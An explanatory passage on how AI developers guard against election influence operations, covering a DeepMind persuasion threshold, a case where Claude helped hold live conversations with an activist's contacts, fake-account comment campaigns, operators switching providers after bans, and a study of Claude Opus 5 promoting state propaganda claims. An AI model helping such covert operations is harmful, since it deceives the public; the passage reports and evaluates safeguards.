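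Google DeepMind's threshold fits the published influence operations less well than its name suggests, because it concerns models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". The MEK-aligned operation, in which Claude helped to hold live conversations with an activist's contacts, came closest to that description. When a user has a model write fifty comments and posts them from fake accounts, the people who read them never interact with the model.

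Anthropic tests its models before release and also uses classifiers and investigations. Other companies disclose much less. Bernard found no clear election policies at xAI, the developer of Grok, and no information from Meta on election safeguards for its AI models. If one developer refuses or bans an operator, the operator can therefore look for another that does neither.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for requests that look innocent until an investigator knows who sent them. But tests before release can measure refusals as well as persuasive power. Quelle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 promoted 13.2% of the claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A developer that ran such a test before launch could see that a new model had become easier to use for state propaganda, and decide whether to correct it before any operator used the model.
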